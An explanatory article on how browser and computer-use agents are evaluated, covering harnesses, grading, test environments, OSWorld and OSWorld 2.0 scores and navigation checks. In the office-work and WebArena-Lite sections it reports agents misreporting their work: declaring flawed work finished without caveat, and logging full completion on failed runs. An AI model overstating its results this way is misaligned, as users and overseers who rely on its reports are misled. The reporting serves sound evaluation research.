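# Evaluating browser agents on navigation, form entry and unexpected dialogs

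## What a browser agent does and what counts as a finished task

A browser agent is an AI model, together with its surrounding software, that carries out tasks on websites by reading pages, clicking, typing and scrolling. A person gives it an instruction in ordinary language, such as to book a table or file a form, and the agent uses the same pages a person would. A computer-use agent is the same kind of system, but it works on a whole desktop, where the browser is one program among several. Evaluating a browser agent means giving it tasks under controlled conditions and deciding whether it followed the instruction correctly on each attempt. Much of the difficulty is in making that decision, because a website can show the same confirmation page even when the agent has entered the wrong date or paid somebody twice.

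### Observing and acting

The agent works in a loop. It receives a view of the current page and chooses an action to advance the task. The software applies that action to the live page. This action may load a new page, update part of the current one, open a dialog or send data. The agent then receives a view of the result and chooses again. Each round is one step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), a security paper on browser agents, lists three ways for the loop to end: the task is complete, the agent can make no further progress, or the agent decides to stop.

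*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes the loop with two equations. At step t, the model M receives a context cₜ, which holds the instruction and the observations and actions so far, and produces an action aₜ = M(cₜ). The environment E, meaning the browser and the website, then returns the next observation oₜ₊₁ = E(oₜ, aₜ). The context can leave out some of this history. The WebVoyager agent kept all its thoughts and actions but only the three latest page views, because too many old pages may confuse the model. The second equation is a simplification, because the next observation also depends on things behind the visible page, such as the website's database and the login session. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) allows for this by treating a task as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which actions change an underlying state that the agent sees only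 in part.

### Three views of a page

The model works from a description of the page, commonly a screenshot, the DOM (Document Object Model) or the accessibility tree. In a screenshot, a form box labeled "Amount" is a pale rectangle at certain pixel positions. The DOM is the page's source as the browser holds it in memory, a tree of nested tags in which the same box is an input tag among layout containers, style attributes and scripts. The accessibility tree is a shorter tree that browsers build for screen readers, and the box takes up one line in it: a textbox with the name "Amount". *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes this tree as the subset of the DOM that is useful for displaying a page's contents, with a role, a text and some properties for each element. *Plan-MCTS* (2026), a paper on planning for web agents, gives its agent the accessibility tree because it leaves out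 decorative tags and scripts but keeps buttons, links and input fields.

The DOM and the accessibility tree do not fully convey overlapping elements, background colours or the contents of images, according to *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024), which presents software that gives many web-agent tests a common interface. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries to click a search button behind an auto-complete menu. The click fails, and the software returns the error message with the next observation so that the agent can try something else. A dialog drawn over a form can cause the same problem. Screenshots show the obstruction plainly, but dense text is hard to read from an image, as He and colleagues found on text-heavy sites. Many agents therefore receive two views of the page at once, or a screenshot with numbered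 boxes drawn around everything clickable.

The choice between reading a page's text and taking screenshots also depends on how many tokens (the units of text a model processes) each uses. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, recommends reading text from the DOM to summarise a Wikipedia article but taking screenshots to shop on Amazon, where the full DOM would use too many tokens. However, reading the accessibility tree of a typical page often uses fewer tokens than a screenshot, according to Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the documentation for its current browser controls.

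### Actions, the harness and the decision to stop

The actions are mostly what a person with a mouse and keyboard could do. Zhou and colleagues sort them into operations on an element (click, hover, type, press a key, scroll), operations on tabs, and moves between addresses, such as going back. To click, the agent has to identify a target by pixel coordinates or by a reference that the software has attached to the element. Coordinates can become wrong when the layout shifts, and references can stop working when the page changes. Anthropic also notes that some content, such as a drawing canvas or a frame embedded from another site, often has no usable entry in the tree. Some tools go beyond the mouse and keyboard. Anthropic's has an action that sets a form field's value directly, and OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model operate the interface by writing code, so that a single call can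 contain many clicks and a loop.

The harness is the software that shows the model the page, carries out its actions and sets its limits. Anthropic stresses that a test result belongs to the model and harness together. One reason is that harnesses set different step budgets, which cap the number of rounds. Experiments by Xie and colleagues and by He and colleagues allowed 15 steps, while *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents under disturbed conditions, allowed 100. These numbers are not directly comparable, because one harness may permit a single action per step and another a batch. Harnesses also differ in how they count errors. In WebVoyager, each attempt to correct a failed action used up a step.

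The agent chooses when to stop, unless it reaches the limit first. In OSWorld, it issues a DONE action, or FAIL if it judges the task impossible, and a correct FAIL earns credit. Anthropic's browser loop has no such signal, and the run ends when the model replies in text without requesting another action. Both setups therefore test the agent's decision to stop. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists stopping too early and failing to verify a result among its categories of agent failure. Anthropic's documentation for desktop control, *Computer use tool*, warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking.

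### An expense claim from start to finish

Suppose an employee gives a browser agent this instruction: "Claim £46.80 for my train to Leeds on 3 September, charge it to project 2207, and submit the claim." The company portal is open and the employee is signed in. The drafts include an unfinished hotel claim from August.

| Step | What the agent observes | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home page with links to payslips, leave and expenses | Clicks "Expenses" |
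| 2 | List of claims, with the August draft and a "New claim" button | Clicks "New claim" |
| 3 | Empty form | Enters the date, category, amount and project code |
| 4 | A dialog over the form: the session will end in 60 seconds | Clicks "Stay signed in" |
| 5 | The form again, with the project code now blank | Enters 2207 again |
| 6 | Complete form | Clicks "Submit" |
| 7 | Confirmation page with a claim number | Reports the number and stops |

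If the harness allowed only one action per step, filling in the form would take four steps and the whole run would take ten. An agent that made no mistakes would then fail under an eight-step budget.

The run counts as finished because the agent reached the right page, left the right value in every field, handled the interruption, and did nothing unsafe or beyond what the employee asked for. A run that meets only three of these four requirements isn't finished, even if it ends on a confirmation page. Small changes to the story show why.

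In a first example, the portal puts a review page between the form and the confirmation. An agent fills in all four fields correctly, keeps the session alive and stops at the review page. It has harmed nothing, but it has not filed the claim.

Wrong values are harder to spot. If the portal expects the month first and the agent types 03/09 for 3 September, the portal records the date as 9 March. The confirmation page still loads and shows a claim number.

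An unhandled interruption usually leads to one of the other failures, because the dialog blocks the next page, clears a field or causes the agent to click the wrong button. It can also make a task fail when all the other requirements are met. For example, suppose a prompt with a "Send for approval" button opens on top of the confirmation page, and the agent reads the claim number behind it, reports success and stops. The page and the values are right and there is no stray change, but the claim doesn't reach an approver. A separate requirement for handling interruptions overlaps with the others, but it is still useful because it helps developers identify what went wrong.

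Finally, the agent may submit the form twice because the portal responds slowly. It has reached the right page, entered the right values in both claims and dealt with the dialog, but the company now owes the employee £93.60, twice the correct amount.

Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, supplies terms for this last case. The requested change is the difference the task asks for at the end, known in program specifications as the postcondition. An unrequested change is any other lasting difference the run leaves, and it breaches what is known as the frame condition. A correct run makes the requested change and leaves everything else as it was. Any visit to a website alters some log or timestamp, but Abrich sets such fields aside because they have no bearing on the task. Abrich's cases closely resemble the double claim. In one, the task is to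 send three payment requests to coworkers who owe a share of a dinner, and a repeat of the last request creates a fourth. In another, a run fills in a business form correctly but also fills in a field the task never mentioned.

Some unsafe actions leave no lasting change. An agent might type the employee's portal password into an unrelated site and still file a correct claim, leaving no sign of the error in the portal's records. Dong and colleagues point out that a final state can look correct even though the run violated a constraint. To judge the fourth requirement, an evaluator therefore needs a record of the agent's actions as well as the final state.

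### The parts of an evaluation

To turn the expense claim into a test, an evaluator needs a task, which consists of the instruction and the criteria for success. The evaluator also needs a starting state, which is the exact condition of the website before the run, including which account is signed in, which page is open and which drafts exist. The starting state has to be the same for every run, or the first run's claim will already be on file when the second begins. The trajectory is the full record of what the agent saw, did and said. The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether the run succeeded, and the score is the resulting number.

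Graders can check the trajectory, the final state of the website, or both. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may say that it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. For the expense claim, a reasonable grader would look up the employee's claims, require exactly one new claim with the four correct values and a status of "awaiting approval", confirm that the August draft is unchanged, and then search the trajectory for unsafe actions.

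A grader can also check progress during the run. Bai and colleagues save the page's DOM after every action, and a script compares it with a list of checkpoints, which are intermediate conditions such as a page reached, a form completed or an action triggered. Checkpoints allow two kinds of score. Strict completion is the share of tasks in which the agent met every requirement. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints it met, so the agent gets credit for unfinished work.

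Partial and strict scores can differ widely. If the expense claim has eight checkpoints (the expenses page, the new form, four field values, the dialog cleared and the confirmation page), the agent that stopped at the review page meets seven, so its partial score is 87.5% and its strict score is zero. The agent that claimed twice meets all eight but still fails the strict test, because the checkpoints cover only required steps and miss the duplicate claim. The difference can even reverse a ranking. An agent that stops at the review page on every claim gets a partial score of 87.5%, while one that completes half its claims perfectly and meets no checkpoints on the rest gets 50%, even though only the second agent gets anyone reimbursed. Partial scores help show where an agent fails, but strict completion is a better measure of whether it can do the job.

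### Early tests of web agents

Tests of this kind go back to *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017), in which agents completed web tasks through low-level keyboard and mouse actions. Crowdworkers wrote the tasks as questions and demonstrated the answers on real websites, and the researchers stored the web traffic so that later runs would meet the same pages. The small tasks from this work, such as filling in a short form or clicking a particular button, became a standard early test. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues set 812 tasks on working copies of whole websites, including a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. They graded whether the result achieved the goal. Many earlier tests had instead compared the agent's actions with a reference sequence, which marked down valid alternatives. In 2024, He and colleagues tested their agent on 643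 tasks across 15 live websites, with pop-ups, floating advertisements and constant updates as part of the test, and had people judge success from the screenshots and actions. The same year, Xie and colleagues extended testing to the whole computer, with 369 tasks across web and desktop programs. Each task had its own starting state and grading script, and many began partway through a piece of work, with files and programs already open.

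## Choosing the tasks and the test environment

The company's real portal is a poor place to test the expense claim, because every successful run would submit a real claim to the finance department. The alternatives are live public websites, self-hosted copies of real software, simulated sites that the evaluator writes, and static screenshots.

### Live, copied, simulated and static websites

| | Live websites | Self-hosted copies | Simulated sites | Static screenshots |
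|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Highest | High, for the software copied | Limited to what the builder wrote | Real screens, no interaction |
| Repeatability | Low | High | High | Complete |
| Resettable state | Rarely | Yes, from a snapshot | Yes | No state to reset |
| Blocking by CAPTCHA | Common | None | None, unless added | None |
| Drift | Constant | None until the copy changes | None until the builder changes it | None, but the screens age |

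Online-Mind2Web sets 300 tasks on 136 live websites. The sites supply their own cookie banners, adverts and slow pages, so evaluators don't have to create them. But evaluators can't control the sites either. A shop may change its prices or layout between one agent's run and the next, and a task about a particular flight expires when the flight leaves. Many sites also use a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, and a run that gets stuck there shows very little about the agent's ability to fill in a form. Evaluators also can't read a live site's database or undo an order, so they mostly set look-up tasks and judge the screenshots. Agents compared on live sites should at least run on the same days, and the published results should give the dates.

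WebArena, by Zhou and colleagues, avoids these problems by running copies of websites on the evaluator's own servers. The grader can check the database for the order or post the task required, and the evaluator can restore a saved snapshot before the next run. WorkArena does something similar with hosted instances of ServiceNow, a commercial platform for office requests and records. However, evaluators can only copy software that is open or licensed to them, which excludes the sites of most airlines, banks and large shops. A frozen copy also becomes less like the current web as it ages.

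REAL avoids the licensing problem by setting its 112 tasks on simulated versions of 11 popular websites. The builder of a simulated site controls its data and clock, and can make a session warning appear when the agent reaches the third field of a form. But a simulated site does only what its builder thought of. On the real site, an agent might reach a booking through search, a saved list or an account page. If the simulation supports only search, an agent that reasonably tries another route fails.

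Static tests have no working site. GUI-Robust shows a model recorded screens, some with anomalies such as pop-up windows, and compares the action it proposes with a recorded answer. This is inexpensive to run and perfectly repeatable, but the proposed click has no effect, so the test can't show whether an agent would notice a mistake and recover from it. High scores on static tests are therefore weak evidence that an agent finishes tasks. For example, OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which measures only how accurately a model locates described items in screenshots of professional software.

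A self-hosted or simulated site seems best for testing form entry and unexpected dialogs. The evaluator has to inspect the saved record and trigger the same dialog at the same moment in every run, and can do neither on a live site. The evaluator can then run a smaller set of tasks on live sites to check whether the results hold there.

### Fixing the harness and disclosing it

An evaluator comparing two models has to give both the same harness and publish its settings so that others can interpret the scores. The settings can make a large difference. On OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the OSWorld tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of the tasks with a budget of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results. More steps don't always help. The older Claude Sonnet 4 scored 43.9% with 50 steps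 and 41.4% with 100, though with one run at each setting the drop may be chance.

Permission to run code can matter about as much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% without it, while Pointer Agent, a product that uses the same model and can also run code, scored 81.5%. Other parts of Pointer's software may explain some of the difference. An agent that can write scripts may also send a form's data straight to the server without touching the form, in which case the test would measure little of its skill at form entry.

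The same applies to the action set, because an action that sets a field's value directly lets the agent skip the calendar pop-up that a person would have to click through. Evaluators should also disclose the number of attempts per task. Agent S3, from the company Simular, averaged 62.6% with GPT-5 when it made one attempt per task, and scored 69.9% when it made ten and chose among them. Choosing among attempts may be sensible for editing a photograph, but not for filing an expense claim, where each completed attempt would submit another claim.

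Page representation and screen size affect what the agent can read. An agent with the accessibility tree receives "46.80" as text, while one working from a screenshot might misread it as 48.60. A larger screen shows more of the form at once, but the text becomes harder to read if the harness shrinks the image before passing it to the model.

Researchers often publish their tasks along with the grading scripts and recordings of earlier runs, so an agent with open web access could search for the wording of its task and find the answer. The harness should block everything except the test sites and log every address the agent visits. Tasks that need the open internet should have a separate score.

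For the expense claim, it might be enough to report the exact model version and reasoning setting, along with these conditions: the agent received screenshots at 1920 by 1080 pixels and the accessibility tree; it could click, type and scroll, with up to five actions per call; it had 40 calls and one attempt; and it could not use code or access any network beyond the portal.

A common harness isn't entirely neutral, because a model may do better with the tools its developer trained it on. In one of its safety comparisons, OpenAI used a generic harness based on tools that both its own and Anthropic's APIs offer, and left out the extra protections in its products. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but a company choosing a product would learn more by testing each model in the harness it comes with. Those results belong in a separate table.

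### OSWorld-Verified is close to its ceiling

The human baseline on OSWorld-Verified is 72.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed it in March 2026 with 75% (Future Humanism, 2026). By June, developers had reported scores of 85.0% for Claude Fable 5, 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.7% for GPT-5.5 (compiled by R&D World, 2026). In the official results, which Yutori copied in August, Fable 5 scored 86.0% with a 100-step budget and without running code. The top entry, at 90.2%, is an agent from Intelligence Indeed that can run code.

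These scores show that agents can reliably do short computer tasks. The median task takes a person about two minutes. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the original OSWorld, found that only about a third of its tasks need more than one application. All of them run on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, with free programs such as LibreOffice and GIMP. Much of the suite therefore has little to do with websites, so the 86% score does not measure the share of web forms an agent would complete correctly. Scores are also already so high that the suite can do little to distinguish strong agents from one another.

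### OSWorld 2.0

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a paper from the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, responds to this with 108 much longer tasks. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, and 69.6% take more than an hour. One task, an expense claim, is far harder than the train ticket to Leeds. The agent has to follow a tutorial in a PDF, use an old reimbursement portal, extract the right amount from messy receipts, and trace the order through an email account and a bank account. Some employee details appear only in an earlier report. A new email changes the task partway through, and the records contain an inconsistency that the agent can settle only by asking the user.

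The environment combines a real desktop with 31 self-hosted websites, including email, banking, team chat, and portals for insurance claims and visa applications. The researchers rebuilt these services to avoid the changing layouts and bot blocking of live sites. Every task begins in the workspace of a consistent fictional user, so dates, amounts and earlier messages agree across sites. The software can deliver messages while the agent works, and a simulated user answers questions from a limited set of facts.

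The tasks have an average of 27.25 checkpoints each. The grader applies them to the final state, so the agent can do the work in any order. Programs do most of the checking. Model judges account for 11.53% of the total score, mainly for judgments such as whether an email suits its context. The researchers also audited the tasks for loopholes and for correct answers that the grader would reject. They publish separate reports on safety.

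When OSWorld 2.0 launched in June 2026, the best result came from Claude Opus 4.8, with maximum reasoning, 500 steps and permission to send several actions in one call. It fully completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. The same model scores about 83% on OSWorld-Verified. The completed tasks contribute 20.6 points to the OSWorld 2.0 partial score, so the other 34.2 points come from the 79.4% of tasks it didn't finish. It earned about 43% of the credit on those tasks, so they weren't mostly near misses. *OSWORLD 2.0* attributes the failures to losing track of the task, with basic clicking and typing playing little part.

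### Why the later scores do not form a ranking

Scores rose quickly after the launch. Steel.dev, which tracks results for browser and computer-use agents, lists the following among others:

| System | Partial score | Strict completion | Who ran it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic; modified tasks and grading, 500 steps |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular, a co-author of the benchmark; its own agent |
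| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not listed | OpenAI; offline tasks only, simulated response times |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.6% | Not listed | Anthropic; average of five runs, 500 steps |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | Not listed | Google; offline tasks only, best of three runs, 500 steps |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI, a co-author; batched actions, 500 steps |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta; its own harness |
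| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | The benchmark's authors; batched actions, 500 steps |

Fable 5.1's score is five points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, but the two are not directly comparable, because Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for its run, and OpenAI left out every task that needs the internet. Google reported the best of three runs, while Anthropic reported a mean for Opus 5, and the best of three runs will on average be higher than the mean.

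The scores for Opus 5 give some idea of how much such choices matter. Besides the two in the table, OpenAI lists 70.2% for a run by the benchmark's creators on the offline tasks, and Tabbit lists 75.4% in a summary of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 release. These four scores span seven points, which is more than the gap between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The 75.4% probably comes from rerunning Opus 5 on the modified tasks. If so, Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5 by 2.5 points under equal conditions, rather than the 7.3 points implied by the table. OpenAI's own comparison, with GPT-6 Astra at 72.6% and Opus 5 at 70.2%, at least uses the same tasks, although the harnesses differ.

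Partial and strict scores can't be combined in one ranking either. Simular Sai, Snorkel's run of Opus 5 and Muse Spark 1.3 rank in that order by partial score and in the reverse order by strict completion. Different harnesses may explain some of this, but the two scores also move in opposite directions within the paper's own runs. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from medium to maximum reasoning, its partial score rose from 33.9% to 41.5%, while its strict completion fell from 9.3% to 8.3%. That drop is one task out of 108, so it is safer to conclude that more reasoning earned more partial credit without completing more tasks.

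Step budgets make the problem worse. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) gives these partial scores for two models:

| Model | 150 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, batched actions | 46.7% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, standard calls | 20.3% | 39.8% | 49.1% |

With a limit of 150 steps, GPT-5.5 looks more than twice as good as the other model, but at 500 steps they perform equally well. GPT-5.5 could batch its actions, so it could do more within the same step limit. Both comparisons are accurate, but either one alone would mislead a reader about how the models differ.

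Steel.dev has no OSWorld 2.0 scores for two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, introduced on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, introduced on 17 November. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 above Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), the Fable 5.2 results exclude nine tasks in which a fallback model stepped in, so the comparison is not exact. The strongest current agents may well do better on OSWorld 2.0 than any in the table.

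### Office work from screenshots

A December 2026 study reached a much more favourable result on a different kind of work. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, set out to build a benchmark of office tasks in the browser but found that the best models made almost no errors. It published the findings instead, as *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026).

The study has 52 main tasks. In each, the agent receives a short brief and some files, which it edits in the web versions of Excel, Word or PowerPoint. It sees only screenshots, with no accessibility tree, no text from inside the document and no direct access to the files. Office draws much of its interface as a picture, so the page source wouldn't show a spreadsheet's cells either. The agent has 15 browser tools, a tool for sending several actions at once, and a tool for declaring the task finished. Most tasks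 allow 120 turns, with 50 more if the agent has to deliver a second file, and all have a two-hour limit.

The test environment combines Office, a live service that Microsoft can change at any time, with files in a OneDrive folder that belongs to the test. After the run, a program with no AI model in it checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit. In the firm's example task, the agent has to fill in a missing total in a spreadsheet, and the program checks that the cell shows 200 and that the other cells haven't changed.

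GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. These are partial scores, but Opus's strict completion was also high. It lost points only on two tasks that involve following a drawn line, so it must have completed the other 50 perfectly, which is at least 96% of the tasks. The other three models scored between 99.5% and 99.9% on those 50 tasks.

Artificial Analysis then gave models the same briefs and files with no browser, only tools for running code, viewing an image and finishing. The top models scored two to three points higher, even though some briefs still named actions in the Office interface, such as pressing Ctrl+X to cut. Working in code also cost much less than using the browser, at $0.087 per attempt instead of $0.17 for Terra and $0.94 instead of $2.90 for Opus. On 25 longer banking tasks, with a median of ten source files each, code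 cut the cost by about 80% for Terra and 90% for the smaller GPT-6 Luna. There is little reason to make an agent click through a web page if it can open the files directly, so the browser matters most where a website offers no other means of access.

Artificial Analysis audited the errors of seven models and found that misread screens caused between 48% and 100% of each model's lost points. Five of the seven, including Opus, Terra and the small Claude Haiku 5.5, lost no points to clicking, typing or saving. For four models, including Terra and Haiku, 29% to 54% of the lost points were on items that the model got wrong on every attempt, so retrying did not help with those.

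The agents rarely reported these errors. They were instructed to finish once they believed the work was complete. Of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, 349 (87%) ended with a report that the work was done and no mention of any limitation. These were a much smaller share of all attempts, since the best models made few mistakes. They are still a serious problem for anyone who relies on the agent's own account, and a grader that used only the closing message would have passed all 349. Nothing signals to a model that it has misread a figure, so asking whether the work is finished won't uncover the error.

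It is fair to call these 52 tasks solved, but not browser work in general. In these tasks, the agent starts with a clear brief and the right files, and uses only one family of programs. The OSWorld 2.0 tasks lack most of that help.

### Picking tasks that still separate agents

Artificial Analysis tried to make its tasks harder by revising them until a model failed, removing shortcuts, and enlarging the parts that had caused errors. None of these changes produced fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use. The order of the top four depended on the two line-following tasks, so ranking those models on the 52-task suite would in effect rank them on visual perception.

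It is probably better to make each step depend on earlier ones. *OSWORLD 2.0* accepted only tasks whose difficulty came from how their parts fit together, and rejected tasks made long by repetition. A form with 50 similar rows mostly tests whether the agent can keep repeating the same step. The claim for the train to Leeds becomes harder in a useful way if the fare is on a receipt in the employee's email, the project code changes in a message that arrives during the run, and someone has already claimed for the outward journey. The clicks are no harder, but the agent now has to find information, keep it up to date and notice a conflict.

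Such tasks need human writers. A small group of trained annotators created about 90% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, learning the software and building each task from start to finish. Questionnaires produced few usable ideas. A language model proposed tasks quickly, but they tended to have unrealistic files, unrelated steps strung together, and scoring that an agent could exploit.

The evaluator should next do a trial run with at least one weak agent and two strong ones from different developers. Tasks that every agent passes don't help compare them. If every agent fails a task, it may be hard or broken, and the simplest way to find out is to have a person attempt it using only the instruction and the environment. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, two people did this for every task. The evaluator should not keep tasks just because one particular model failed them, since this lowers that model's score relative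 to its rivals.

Cost limits how many hard tasks an evaluator can run. According to Steel.dev, a single run of Claude Opus 4.7 through OSWorld 2.0 cost about $3,870, or $36 per task. For most purposes, a few dozen well-chosen tasks that the evaluator can repeat will be more useful than a hundred that run once. Keeping some tasks unpublished also helps, because later models then can't find the answers or train on them.

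Easy tasks are still useful for measuring the effect of unexpected dialogs. If an agent completes 98% of a set of forms without interruption, and the evaluator then adds a dialog to each one, almost any large fall in the score must come from the dialogs. If the agent completed only 40% of the forms without dialogs, it would be much harder to tell which failures the dialogs had caused.

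## Testing navigation

An agent has to reach the expense form before it can fill it in, so navigation tests come first. The evaluator has to check that the agent reached the right page and that the page is in the right state. When an employee asks for September's claims, for example, the agent fails if it opens the claims list with an August filter on.

### Address, content, record and checkpoints

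The easiest check compares the final URL with the expected one. This works when the URL contains everything the instruction specified. In one WebArena task, the agent must find the merge requests (proposed code changes) assigned to the user, and Zhou and colleagues require an exact match with a URL that includes the user's name as a filter. In *WebSuite* (2024), the URL of a shop's confirmation page includes the cart and the shipping address, so it is enough to verify an order. The expense portal, however, would probably show the same confirmation URL whether the date was right or wrong.

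Address checks also need some tolerance, because sites add tracking codes and session numbers to addresses. An error page can keep the address of the page that failed to load. To handle both problems, the grader in ServiceNow's *Network Event Based Evaluation* reads the browser's request log, drops any parameters the evaluator lists as irrelevant, and can require that the last page request returned status 200, the code for success.

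An agent may reach the right page without completing the task. *WebArena-Verified*, ServiceNow's documentation for a corrected release of WebArena, describes an agent that has to retrieve data but only opens the page that shows it. The original grader passed this run, but the corrected one also requires the agent to return the data and report what kind of task it performed.

Checking the page's content catches some of these errors. For a task that asks the agent to post a question about needing a car in New York, the WebArena grader finds the newest post, confirms that it is in the "nyc" forum, and looks for the words "a car in NYC". The evaluator should reload the page before such a check, because a form can display values that the agent typed but did not save.

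When a task changes stored data, the resulting record is the best evidence that the agent completed it, whichever route it took. A log of browser requests is a weaker substitute. The agent in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) can create a forum post without sending the request that the WebArena-Verified grader checks for, so the grader doesn't detect the finished post. But opening a to-do list changes nothing in the database, so the evaluator has to rely on the page address, the page content or the request log. *WebRetriever* (2026) gives a model judge the log, the final screenshot and the full list of addresses visited.

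Checkpoints show how far a failed run got. *WebCanvas* (2024) limits them to "key nodes", the steps that every successful route must include. It identifies these steps by URL where possible, because a redesign can break references to specific buttons. *WebPageBench* (2026) checks recorded events, such as an item being added to a basket, and generally accepts them in any order. For quantities, it uses the last event, so an agent that adds two units and then a third fails a task that requires two.

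### Why a fixed click path is a poor standard

The employee could reach the expense form from the home page, the search box or a bookmark. A grader that compares each click with one recorded demonstration accepts only one of these routes. According to *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2025), annotators can't list every possible route, and human reviewers often score agents higher than path matching does. Some graders allow extra clicks between the recorded ones, but an agent that takes another route still loses credit.

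Path-matching scores are also hard to interpret because they don't distinguish mistakes from valid alternatives to the human's steps. In *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026), an agent that chose each action as it went matched 82% of the steps in human demonstrations on WebArena, while one that planned the whole task in advance matched 58%. The paper suggests that the second agent scored lower because it couldn't predict what it would encounter. That may be right, but the agent may also have taken more valid alternative steps.

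A reference route is more useful for judging the length of an agent's route. *DetourBench* (2026) searches its simulated environments exhaustively for the shortest successful route and reports an agent's excess steps separately from its success. Planning the shortest route requires complete knowledge of the environment, so an agent that has to look around will normally take more steps even if it navigates well.

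### Measuring progress after each step

Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, measure progress without assuming a route. WebArena-Lite is a selection of 165 WebArena tasks. The reviewers divided each task into subgoals that they could verify from the recorded evidence, and marked which ones held after every action. For a task with m subgoals, let zₖ(t) be 1 if subgoal k is verified after step t, and 0 otherwise. Then:

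P(t) = [z₁(t) + z₂(t) + … + zₘ(t)] / m

Δ(t) = P(t) − P(t − 1)

P(t) is the share of subgoals verified after step t. Δ(t) is positive when the step made progress and negative when it undid some.

Suppose the instruction is "Show my September travel claims that are awaiting approval." The four subgoals are that the claims list is open, the category is set to travel, the month is set to September, and the status is set to awaiting approval.

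| Step | Action | Subgoals verified | P(t) | Δ(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the claims list | List | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| 2 | Sets the category to travel | List, category | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| 3 | Scrolls down the page | List, category | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | Sets the month to September | List, category, month | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 5 | Resets the month while looking for the status filter | List, category | 0.50 | −0.25 |
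| 6 | Stops and reports success | List, category | 0.50 | 0 |

The run fails with a final progress of 0.50. Gan and colleagues also record the highest progress reached during the run, which here is 0.75. The drop shows that the agent set the month correctly and then lost that setting, rather than never finding the month filter.

The wording of the subgoals affects the result. If a subgoal for the expense claim is "the expenses page is open", progress falls when the agent correctly moves on to the form. "The agent has opened the expenses page" avoids this because it stays true after the agent leaves the page. The formula also gives every subgoal equal weight unless the task specifies otherwise, so opening a list can count as much as submitting a claim.

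Evidence that an agent has completed each subgoal should come from the website, because agents overestimate their own progress. In seven of the failed runs in the audit, the agent recorded 100% completion in its notes.

### Where 102 failed runs went wrong

Gan and colleagues applied this kind of review to GPT-5.5, which had a limit of 25 steps, a running memory and written guidance on the tasks. After they corrected the automatic grader's mistakes, 102 runs still counted as failures. In each, reviewers identified the first consequential error, meaning the earliest action, omission or unsupported belief that materially reduced the chance of finishing within the remaining steps.

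| First consequential error | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scrolling up and down without finding anything new | 32 | 31.4% |
| Exploration unfinished when the steps ran out | 13 | 12.7% |
| Answer given before the agent had the evidence | 13 | 12.7% |
| Invalid action that the software could not carry out | 9 | 8.8% |
| Form or edit left incomplete | 8 | 7.8% |
| All other errors | 27 | 26.5% |

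The last row includes seven runs that repeated the same action in the same state, three that repeated searches and two that went back and forth between pages. Together with the scrolling loops, these make 44 runs (43%) whose first serious error was repetition. Only six runs went wrong by choosing the wrong value or item.

These counts describe one older model in one harness, with a single run per task. "Exploration unfinished" means that the agent ran out of steps before reaching the page or state it needed, so a larger step budget would turn some of those runs into successes or move them into other rows.

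### What subgoal grading reveals

An agent that finds the right page and then clicks the wrong button gets the same final score as one that never finds the page. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases with ten simulated websites that record what each action accomplished. The paper counts exploration as successful if the last item the agent opened before first attempting the final action was the right one. Two small models, UI-TARS and GUI-Owl, completed 37.1% and 34.4% of tasks. UI-TARS found the right item more often (49.2% against 43.3%), but GUI-Owl was more likely to finish the task once it had found the item (78.6% against 73.9%), so a developer would need to improve different skills in each model.

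Some of these sites also contain decoys, items that match the target in a list and show their differences only on their own pages. As the number of decoys rose from one to three, agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 kept about 90% of their exploration success, while the other four lost between 26% and 49% of theirs. An evaluator could add decoys to the expense portal by creating several drafts with the same title and amount but different project codes.

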